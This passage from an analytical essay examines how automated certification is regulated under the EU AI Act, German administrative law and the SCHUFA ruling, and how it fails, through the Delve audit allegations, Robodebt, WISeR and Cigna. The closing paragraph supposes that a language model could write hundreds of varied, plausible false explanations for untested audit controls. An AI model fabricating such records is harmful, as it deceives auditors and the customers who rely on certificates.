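- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by correcting the grammar of a decision.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, as when a school looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading. It must not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
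- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or translating a file.

A system that profiles people never qualifies. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely behaviour.

In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, the European Commission tells providers to read these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A system that makes a "value judgement" about data relevant to a decision, for instance by marking documents as useful or less useful, does more than a narrow procedural task. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself qualify a system for the exemption. The draft and the Commission's *Essential Services* page give many examples, including some closely matched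 pairs.

| Setting | Exempt | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Visa interview | Highlights word-for-word differences between two statements | Labels a difference as a credibility concern |
| Visa file | Checks that the required documents are present | Checks whether a signature is copied |
| Court | Sorts claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Recommends whether a claim is admissible |
| Public benefits | Tells the case handler the applicant's age | Flags the application for possible fraud |

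The first pair supports the idea of quoting a patient's note without interpreting it. The second is more surprising, because verifying a document can be very mechanical. The Commission counts even checks of a document's chip and cryptographic keys as high-risk when they are part of a visa decision. It reasons that the officer relies on the result when deciding what evidence to believe. On this view, a factual finding can influence the substance of a decision.

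Some of the exemptions look generous by that standard. A system may flag incomplete visa forms so that staff can return them, although an applicant near a deadline could lose the chance to apply. It may also summarise medical reports for someone deciding on healthcare benefits, as long as that person reviews the relevant information in the reports. Omissions from a summary are hard to spot, however.

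The Commission is stricter about courts. It classes as high-risk any system that helps a judge assess even one element of a case, and it denies the exemption to software that drafts payment orders for undisputed debts. A European version of Los Angeles's Default Assistant would therefore probably be high-risk, although it only marks whether requirements are satisfied and leaves the judgment to a person.

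The boundary of profiling is unclear. In the draft, the European Commission accepts that classifying people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because profiling must involve some prediction, assessment or judgement. But it also gives an example of profiling in which a system assigns pupils to schools using home addresses, catchment areas, free places and siblings' schools. Much of that work is matching data to fixed rules. If it counts as profiling, comparing a patient's potassium with a limit might count too.

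### Systems that work together

A company might try to escape the rules by splitting a high-risk system into parts that look harmless. The European Commission would assess the parts as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. In one of its examples, an AI system calculates how often travellers on different routes overstay their visas, without identifying anyone. A non-AI program then applies those rates to named travellers and flags some of them for extra checks. The combination is high-risk, although neither part is high-risk alone.

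A procedural part can keep its exemption if it is separable and does not feed into outputs that materially influence how the authority examines a case. For example, a system that checks forms for completeness and sends them to a clerk could qualify, but it might not if its results also fed a model that scored applicants. This seems right because an attestor's report is easier to question when a person reads it than when another program turns it into part of a score.

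Providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies for the exemption. Under the draft, they must document their reasoning and register the exempted system in an EU database. Regulators can overrule them, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and the European Commission counts sales materials as evidence of that purpose. A vendor that sold an attestor as a way to "screen out unsuitable patients" would find it hard to argue that the software only checked dates.

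The guidance may still change. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page describes it as a draft that was open for consultation until 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

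The rules for high-risk systems also don't apply yet. They were due to apply to systems in the listed areas from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed that date. The law firm Cooley says the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the trade association Leaseurope, the rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

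### German law and the room a rule leaves

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, restricts fully automated administrative acts, which are binding decisions in individual cases. An authority may issue one only if a legal provision permits the automation and the rule that the software applies leaves the authority neither discretion nor a margin of judgment.

Discretion (*Ermessen*) concerns what the authority does once the legal conditions are met. If a law provides that an authority "may" revoke a permit after a violation, an official has to decide whether to revoke it. A margin of judgment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) concerns whether a condition is met. Examiners have one when they mark a state examination, because courts will correct a procedural mistake but will not usually re-mark the paper.

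These categories don't match the difference between checkable and judgment conditions. German trade law lets authorities ban a person from running a business for being "unreliable". That word needs interpretation, but courts fully review how authorities apply it and treat each case as having one correct answer, so the authority has no margin of judgment. On its wording, section 35a would therefore allow software to find a trader unreliable, provided that another law permitted the automation and the authority had no choice about what followed. Requiring a separate law is an important safeguard because the legislature has to consider each kind of decision before anyone automates it.

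German law also deals sensibly with facts outside the checklist. An authority that issues automated decisions must consider significant facts that a person reports and the automated procedure would miss. Tax returns have a free-text field for such facts. Filling it in is a reason for an official to handle the return personally, so the software doesn't have to interpret what the taxpayer wrote.

The hospital could put a similar box on its consent form and send every entry to a clinician. The clinician would then talk to a patient who wrote "my son told me to sign", without any system first judging whether the sentence mattered. But a patient under pressure may leave the box blank, especially if her son is watching.

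### When a score is the decision

The EU Court of Justice took a third approach in its SCHUFA ruling (case C-634/21) of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan because of her score, she asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in outline but refused to disclose how it weighted the data. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

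Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU Court of Justice held that calculating a person's credit score was itself such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract with that person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan to people with a low score.

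The Court was worried about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, a rejected borrower could demand an explanation from a bank that did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but it would not have to explain because it would not have made the decision. In a later case, in which a phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, the Court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles used to reach such a result.

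The ruling does not ban credit scores. Article 22 permits automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Court set no numerical threshold for "draws strongly". A high rate of agreement between scores and lending decisions does not prove that a bank relies on the scores, since a bank that investigated every applicant itself might reach the same results as SCHUFA. A better test would give loan officers files that differ only in the score and measure how often their decisions changed.

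### Three tests for the clinical-trial attestor

The reasoning behind each of these laws can be used to test parts of the hospital's system, even though none of them was written with trial certificates in mind. Enrolment in a drug trial is not clearly on the AI Act's high-risk list, and a hospital that enrols a patient isn't issuing an administrative act. Article 6(3) provides the task test, section 35a the rule test, and the SCHUFA ruling the effect test.

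| What the system does | Task: is it procedural? | Rule: what does it leave open? | Effect: is the output a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports whether 24 hours passed | Yes | Nothing | Yes, if a fail ends the enrolment |
| Rates the explanation of risks as adequate | No, it makes a value judgement | What counts as adequate | Yes, if doctors usually accept the rating |
| Sends every free-text entry to a clinician | Yes, if it adds no label | Nothing | No, unless the enrolment has to wait |

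Under the Commission's draft, the high-risk category for biometrics excludes one-to-one biometric verification, such as an identity check that compares a patient's face with her passport.

The tests give different answers for the 24-hour rule. Checking it is procedural and leaves nothing to weigh, but a patient who signed after 22 hours may lose her only chance of treatment because of the result, with no person involved. A pass has less effect, because a doctor still has to decide whether to give her the drug. The hospital should therefore let a patient who fails ask a person to review the result. The reviewer could discover that a clock was wrong or that the patient had received the sheet on paper a day earlier. The reviewer could not excuse the missing two hours unless the ethics committee had granted the power to make exceptions.

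The task test is the easiest to apply before anyone uses the system, but it depends heavily on how the vendor describes the product. Examining the rule is a better way to find value judgments, as long as the hospital asks whether a condition needs interpretation and not only whether German law would recognise a margin of judgment. Neither test would detect a change in how people use the certificate. The same software could inform doctors' decisions in March and effectively make them by September if the doctors had stopped opening the files. To detect such a change, the hospital would have to keep measuring how often doctors read the evidence and how often they disagree with the certificate.

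## Failures of automated certification in practice

An automated check can fail because of the model, the rule or the institution. The model is at fault when it misapplies a sound rule, for example by misreading a date. The rule is at fault when the software applies it correctly but it measures the wrong thing. The institution is at fault when the people who run, pay for or rely on the check use it badly. If doctors stop opening the files, for example, the check can fail even though the software never makes a mistake.

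| Kind of failure | How it would look at the hospital | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| Form without fact | The record contains notes of a conversation about risks that never happened | Delve (alleged) |
| A proxy treated as the condition | The system uses the ward's average waiting time instead of this patient's | Robodebt |
| A check that becomes a merits decision | A contractor checks whether files support treatment, and earns more when they don't | WISeR (a risk in its design) |
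| A reader who takes a certificate to mean too much | A doctor signs whatever the system has passed | Cigna's bulk denials |

### Form without fact: Delve

Delve, an American start-up, sold software that helped companies obtain security certifications. Large customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's security measures. A Type II report also covers whether those measures worked over a period, such as three months. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), two students left MIT in 2023 to build the company, which was soon valued at $300 million.

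In March 2026 a former customer of Delve, writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver, accused the company of selling security paperwork without the security. *Delve* alleges that the company supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place, marked security training as complete for employees who had done none, and wrote the auditors' conclusions before any auditor saw the evidence. The auditors then allegedly signed whatever they received. DeepDelver admits that their own company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate.

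The main evidence is a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of draft reports, 494 of them for SOC 2. DeepDelver searched those 494 reports for a stock sentence about security software and found it in 493. A sentence with a grammatical mistake appeared in 492. This is strong evidence of a shared template, but it doesn't show that the reports were nearly identical, and companies with similar security could honestly share a description of it.

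The test results are harder to explain. All 259 Type II reports in the leak stated that the auditor could not test a control on staff changes because the company had made no significant changes during the period. Even if 95% of companies make none in three months, the chance that 259 unrelated companies would all make none is about 1 in 600,000. Every report also stated that the auditor could not test the company's cyber insurance because no cyber incident had occurred, although an auditor can check for insurance by asking to see the policy.

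Delve replied in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that it does not issue reports. It said that it gives customers a draft to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final version. It described the shared wording as normal for the industry and the board minutes as templates for customers to adapt. The 259 identical results could have been placeholders that the auditors later replaced, but that would not explain why a draft needed results before anyone had done the tests.

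The company's tone later changed. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik apologised to customers and wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. He said the company was removing some audit firms from its network and halting any automation that touched the auditors' work. But he also called the posts a smear campaign by someone who had bought the product under false pretences to steal data. In a separate announcement, Delve offered customers free repeat audits and maintained that it does not fake evidence.

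Both sides agree that Delve prepared draft reports and supplied template minutes, that a spreadsheet linking to the drafts became public, and that some of the audit firms did not meet the standards Delve now applies. They dispute whether auditors signed the prepared conclusions without testing anything. Someone could settle this by comparing the final reports with the drafts and asking the auditors for records of their tests. The Tech reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator has removed Delve from its directory, and Inc. names Lovable and Wispr Flow among the customers that announced a move to rival platforms. These decisions show a loss of confidence in Delve but do not prove its guilt.

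The dispute has also reached a federal court in Texas, in a case that a Law360 docket listing dates to 5 April 2026. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, Heidi White and Kristen Beltran are suing Delve, the recruiting company Mercor, and the company behind LiteLLM, a software library through which hackers stole personal data from Mercor. Mercor was not a Delve customer, but LiteLLM had obtained its certifications through Delve. The complaint alleges at least 494 fabricated reports, which matches the number of SOC 2 files in the leak, so the figure does not look like independent confirmation. As of ComplianceHub.Wiki's April article, the allegations were unproven and no court had found any defendant liable.

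It is also unclear whether an honest audit would have prevented the theft, since a company can have every control on a SOC 2 list and still have its credentials stolen. The attackers stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM and released two malicious versions, which were available for about 40 minutes.

If the allegations are true, the fault was institutional. DeepDelver says that the product contained almost no AI, despite its marketing, so a better model would not have helped. This kind of audit relies on different people preparing and judging the evidence. Delve let customers use their own auditor or choose one from its network, and an auditor that depends on Delve for business has a reason not to fail Delve's customers.

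### A proxy treated as the condition: Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office usually held only a total for the year or for the period an employer said the job had lasted. The scheme divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual income. If the person did not supply payslips or bank records to correct the figure, the government could raise a debt based on the average.

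Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $100. Ana has no work for 13 fortnights and claims the benefit. She then works for 13 fortnights at $1,800 each and claims nothing. Her income for the year is 13 × $1,800 = $23,400, which averages $900 over 26 fortnights. At that income, her benefit would have been

$500 − 0.5 × ($900 − $100) = $100

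She received $500 in each of the 13 fortnights, so the scheme would calculate a debt of 13 × $400 = $5,200, even though she owes nothing.

Now suppose Ben earns the same amount in the same pattern, but claims the benefit in the fortnights he works and hides his wages.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,800 |
| Benefit received | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| True debt | $0 | $6,500 |
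| Debt by averaging | $5,200 | $5,200 |

Averaging can produce the same wrong debt for an honest claimant and a dishonest one. It works well for people with steady wages, because their average is close to what they earned each fortnight. But people on benefits often have casual or seasonal jobs, so the method was least reliable for many of the people the government used it on.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal that ministers approved did not mention this problem. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services unfavourable draft advice too, and the department never had it finalised. The Commission heard from the mothers of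 two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

Claimants also won some individual appeals from 2017. The government did not challenge those rulings in a higher court, where a loss would have set a public precedent, and kept using averaging on everyone else. It conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019. When approving a settlement in 2021, the court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

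Robodebt's software did the arithmetic correctly and used no machine learning. The first fault was the rule, which replaced a person's actual fortnightly income with an average. The second was the government's decision to keep the rule after lawyers and tribunals had objected. Robodebt differs from over-claiming, where a system treats a matter of judgment as checkable, because a payslip can verify fortnightly income. The government skipped that check because payslips are slow and expensive to collect, and left the people it accused to collect them.

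### A check that becomes a merits decision: WISeR

Medicare, the American health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, pays only for care that is "reasonable and necessary". Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to get approval in advance. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year trial of advance approval in six states under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The trial covers a short list of services that CMS considers prone to waste, including skin substitutes for wounds, nerve stimulators and some knee and spine procedures.

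A doctor in those states can send the patient's records to a private contractor before treatment. The contractor uses AI and other software to help determine whether the request meets Medicare's existing coverage rules. If the doctor skips this step, the contractor reviews the claim after treatment but before Medicare pays. Software may not refuse a request by itself, because a licensed clinician must decide whether a service fails to qualify. A doctor whose request is refused can resubmit it with more evidence.

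CMS has good reason to look harder at some of these services. By its figures, Medicare's spending on skin substitutes outside hospital stays rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, a 40-fold increase that more wounds alone can't explain.

The coverage rules mix time requirements with medical judgment. For a steroid injection into the spine, the patient must generally have tried about four weeks of gentler treatment, such as physiotherapy, without success. A program can count the weeks, but someone has to judge whether treatment failed for a patient whose pain fell from 8 to 6 out of 10. So a contractor that reports whether a request meets the rules has often decided whether the patient needs the injection. Patients can still have the treatment after a refusal, but they or their doctor may have to pay for it, and many will go without it.

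CMS pays the contractors a share of the spending that their reviews avert, adjusted for the quality of their work, which gives them a reason to judge such cases strictly. If the share were 15% and an injection and its related costs came to $2,000, a refusal that stood would earn the contractor $300, and an approval would earn nothing. Without telling anyone to be harsh, the contractor could set the software's threshold so that more borderline files reach clinicians already marked as likely refusals.

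Taking the money back after a successful appeal would not remove much of that incentive if few people appeal. The health research organisation KFF found that patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals that private Medicare plans issued in 2023, and that about 82% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. At those rates, about 10% of refusals would be reversed, and a contractor would keep about 90% of its fees. WISeR could do better, since doctors can resubmit a request without limit and CMS can penalise poor reviews. But resubmitting takes up doctors' time, and the contractor does not compensate them for it.

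The approval rate and the money saved cannot show whether the contractors refuse too many requests. Spending could fall because of less waste or less care, and doctors may stop requesting treatments they expect to be refused. It would be better to have clinicians with no stake in the savings review a random sample of refusals against the coverage rules. The inspector general of the US health department did this for private Medicare plans in 2022 and found that 13% of the refused requests for advance approval in its sample had met Medicare's rules. One common cause was that plans had applied clinical criteria that Medicare's rules did not contain, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan.

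That is role drift by an institution, and it can come from people as well as software. WISeR's contractors could drift the same way even if their model read every record accurately. The simplest remedy is to pay them a flat fee for each review and deduct money for both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. The contractors would be somewhat less eager to find waste, but CMS could trust their refusals more.

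### Readers who take a certificate to mean more than it says

WISeR relies on a clinician to catch wrong refusals, and that works only if the clinician reads the file. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system at the American insurer Cigna that compared patients' diagnoses with the tests and treatments Cigna would pay for. The system flagged mismatches, and company doctors signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process speeds up payment for cheap, routine procedures and does not use AI. But nobody can read a patient's file in that time, so the doctors were signing refusals without judging the cases themselves.

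If ProPublica's account is right, the fault at Cigna was institutional. The software worked as intended, and the company designed a process in which reading the file was unnecessary. A hospital could produce the same result unintentionally by giving one doctor 200 certificates to countersign in one morning.

Readers can also be misled when they do pay attention. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians who had been trained in using AI six written cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. Half of them got sound advice throughout, while the others got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Medical degrees and AI training did not fully protect the physicians given flawed advice, who scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for those given sound advice. The gap probably overstates how far the errors misled them, because good advice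 may also have raised the other group's scores. A third group with no advice would have separated the two effects.

Customers who received security certificates often had less reason to read them closely. DeepDelver describes large customers that "just tick some internal box" and never open the report. Others asked for the results of a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, and the company had none. Corporate Compliance Insights argues that buyers ask whether a supplier has a SOC 2 report when they should ask whether the supplier does what the report claims. Even an honest Type II report covers only the listed controls over a stated period. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be liable, which gives buyers a reason to read more carefully.

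Michael Power, a professor of accounting, explained this pattern long before language models. In *The Audit Society* (1997) he examined the rapid growth of auditing in British hospitals, universities and public services. His explanation has roughly four steps:

1. Auditors can't observe most of what a large organisation does, so they check its system for controlling its own work.
2. The organisation learns to produce records that make this system easy to audit.
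3. Readers take a clean audit as comfort about the work itself.
4. When the work fails, people blame the particular audit and demand more auditing.

Delve's template minutes closely fit the second step. A board meeting is supposed to make directors think about security, but an auditor sees only the minutes, so a company under pressure can supply minutes even if its directors never did that thinking. Power also described a less obvious danger, that the audit changes the work. A hospital whose certificates list quiz scores may train patients to pass the quiz and spend less time finding out what they are afraid of.

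Power's account explains why people keep trusting weak audits, but it is less useful for predicting which audits will be weak. An inspector who tries a door's handle learns whether the door is locked, whatever the paperwork looks like. The hospital could similarly test its doctors by slipping a few certificates with known defects into each doctor's pile, with a safeguard to stop them from taking effect, and counting how many the doctor catches. If a doctor would notice 90% of defects when reading but opens only one file in 20, the review catches 4.5% of them. Having the doctor read a random tenth of the files properly would be better than collecting a signature on all of them.

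### Human certifiers fail too

American banks certified facts they had not checked, without any AI, in a scandal the press called "robo-signing". In many states, a bank that wanted to take a house from a borrower in default had to give the court an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone who had personally checked the loan records. After the housing crash, banks and the companies that managed their loans had far more cases than they could check. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the lender GMAC, testified that he signed up to 10,000 documents a month (about one per minute of working time) and did not verify most of what he was swearing to.

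Employees at a company called DocX signed other people's names on mortgage documents. Its founder, Lorraine Brown, admitted in 2012 to a scheme involving more than a million of them. The same year, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Each affidavit was supposed to establish that the borrower had stopped paying, how much was owed, and to whom. Many of the borrowers had stopped paying, but some of the documents were wrong.

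In robo-signing, people signed documents in the proper form without checking the facts, and courts relied on the signatures. It also shows that people can fail at great scale when their employer rewards volume. So neither the motive nor the basic method at issue in the Delve case is new, but automation makes three things worse.

Automated certification can spread a mistake faster than staff would. At its peak, Robodebt started about 20,000 reviews a week, roughly as many as staff had previously handled in a year. At those rates, a mistake that goes unnoticed for six months would affect about 10,000 people if staff did the reviews and about 520,000 if the automated scheme did. GMAC needed a person to sign each document, which at least limited how many it could produce. An agency can recreate such a limit by releasing the first few hundred results, checking them by hand and waiting for appeals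 before it runs the rest.

Scale also matters because checking gets harder to fund as certificates get cheaper. Suppose a certificate costs $50 to produce by hand and $1 by software, and a proper review costs $20. Reviewing every certificate adds 40% to the cost of the manual process but makes the automated one 21 times as expensive. Managers who bought the software to save money will be tempted to cut the review first, even though the automated process with review, at $21 per certificate, would still cost less than the manual process did without it.

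The third failure is uniform error. Suppose 100 clerks handle 100 files each, and every clerk has a 2% chance of misunderstanding a rule. On average, two clerks get it wrong and spoil 200 files, and a supervisor can find them because their results differ from everyone else's. If one program handles all 10,000 files and has the same 2% chance of containing the mistake, the average is still 200 spoiled files, but the program will spoil either none or all 10,000, and running it again will produce the same answers. Uniformity makes the mistake easier to correct once someone finds it. An agency with good records can identify every affected person and correct all their files together, whereas nobody could easily reconstruct which of Stephan's affidavits were true.

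Ordinary software can cause all of these problems, as it did in Robodebt. Language models extend them to work that used to need a human reader, such as deciding from a patient's notes whether physiotherapy had failed. They could also make false records harder to spot. Investigators could compare signatures on the DocX papers, and DeepDelver found the same missing word in all 259 Type II reports. A language model could have written 259 different explanations of why nobody tested the controls, each with correct grammar and details that fit the company.
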